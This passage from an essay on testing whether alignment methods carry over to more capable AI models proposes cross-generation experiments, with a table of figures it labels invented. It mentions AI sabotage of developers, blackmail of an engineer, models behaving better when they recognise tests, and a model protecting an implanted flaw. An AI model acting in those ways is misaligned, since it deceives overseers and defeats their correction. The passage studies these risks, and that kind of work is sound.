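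Newer models did better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. The improved score is compatible with better training, which would support the carry-over argument, and with the models' greater awareness of being evaluated, which would undermine it.

### Why today's results don't reach superintelligence

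All of these experiments used models that people can still catch misbehaving at least some of the time. A current model that tried to sabotage its developers would probably fail. If it behaves well, that could be because it has good values or because sabotage wouldn't work. Only the first reason would still apply to a system that could expect to succeed. Researchers can design tests in which sabotage seems to have a chance of success, but these become less convincing as models get better at recognising tests.

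The researchers also needed to know what good behaviour looked like. Everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't blackmail an engineer, but people will find it much harder to say whether a superintelligence's plan for a new financial system, or for training its own successor, is what they would want if they understood it. Leike pointed out that many current methods depend on people being able to make that kind of judgment.

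Today's methods may still work on far more capable models. Teaching a model the reasons behind its rules might work even better on a more capable model, which would understand those reasons better. It might also produce a model that can explain the rules perfectly but doesn't care about them. Researchers can't learn which to expect by running larger versions of the same experiments on the same generation of models.

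### What to compare from one model to the next

Companies already report how each new model compares with the previous one, but they keep changing their methods, so these comparisons provide little evidence about whether a method still works on later models. A better experiment would apply one method, unchanged, to several generations of models. The figures below are invented and show how often each model misbehaves in audits that its developers never trained on.

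| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment training | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| The original method, unchanged | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| The company's latest method | 6% | 5% | 4% |

The middle row shows that the original method has become less effective with each model. It removed 90% of the misbehaviour in the first model, 80% in the second and only 60% in the third. The bottom row doesn't show this decline, because the company has kept finding new methods. That works as long as it can find them in time. If the middle row had stayed near 6% or fallen, that would be some of the best evidence yet for carry-over.

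A company could do this for Kutasov and colleagues' advice data or for the documents about a specification. Outsiders could do some of it with open models, but they usually can't retrain the most capable models.

Researchers could also write down which methods they expect to fail on the next model, and how, before anyone trains it. Accurate predictions would suggest that they understand why their methods work. This would also be a fair test for theorists. If someone with a theory of how training generalises predicted failures that experimenters missed, that would be strong evidence that the field needs more such theorists.

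Developers could test detection separately by implanting the same kinds of fault in each generation of models and having auditors look for them with the same tools every time, without knowing which models have faults. If the auditors find 80% of the faults in one generation, 60% in the next and 40% in the one after, developers should expect to miss most of the faults in their next model, even if it scores well. Implanted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so even a steady 80% might overstate how many natural faults auditors would find.

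In the most direct test, developers would imitate the handovers by having one model supervise the training of a slightly more capable one, which would then supervise the next, and so on for several steps. They would use tasks with known answers so that people could check the results at the end of the chain. The developers would give the first model a small, known flaw and see whether it shrank, stayed the same or grew along the chain. Burns and colleagues tried something similar on chess puzzles, but they measured how well a skill passed from one model to another. Developers could also repeat the experiment with a first model that was trying to preserve the flaw, because a flaw that would otherwise fade might survive if a model protected it.

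Even a perfect record would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a method has worked on five generations of models in a row. If you start with no idea how reliable it is and treat every generation as equally hard, a standard formula puts the chance that it will work on all of the next m generations at 6 / (6 + m). That is about 86% for one more generation and about 38% for ten. If later generations are harder to align than earlier ones, the true chance is lower.
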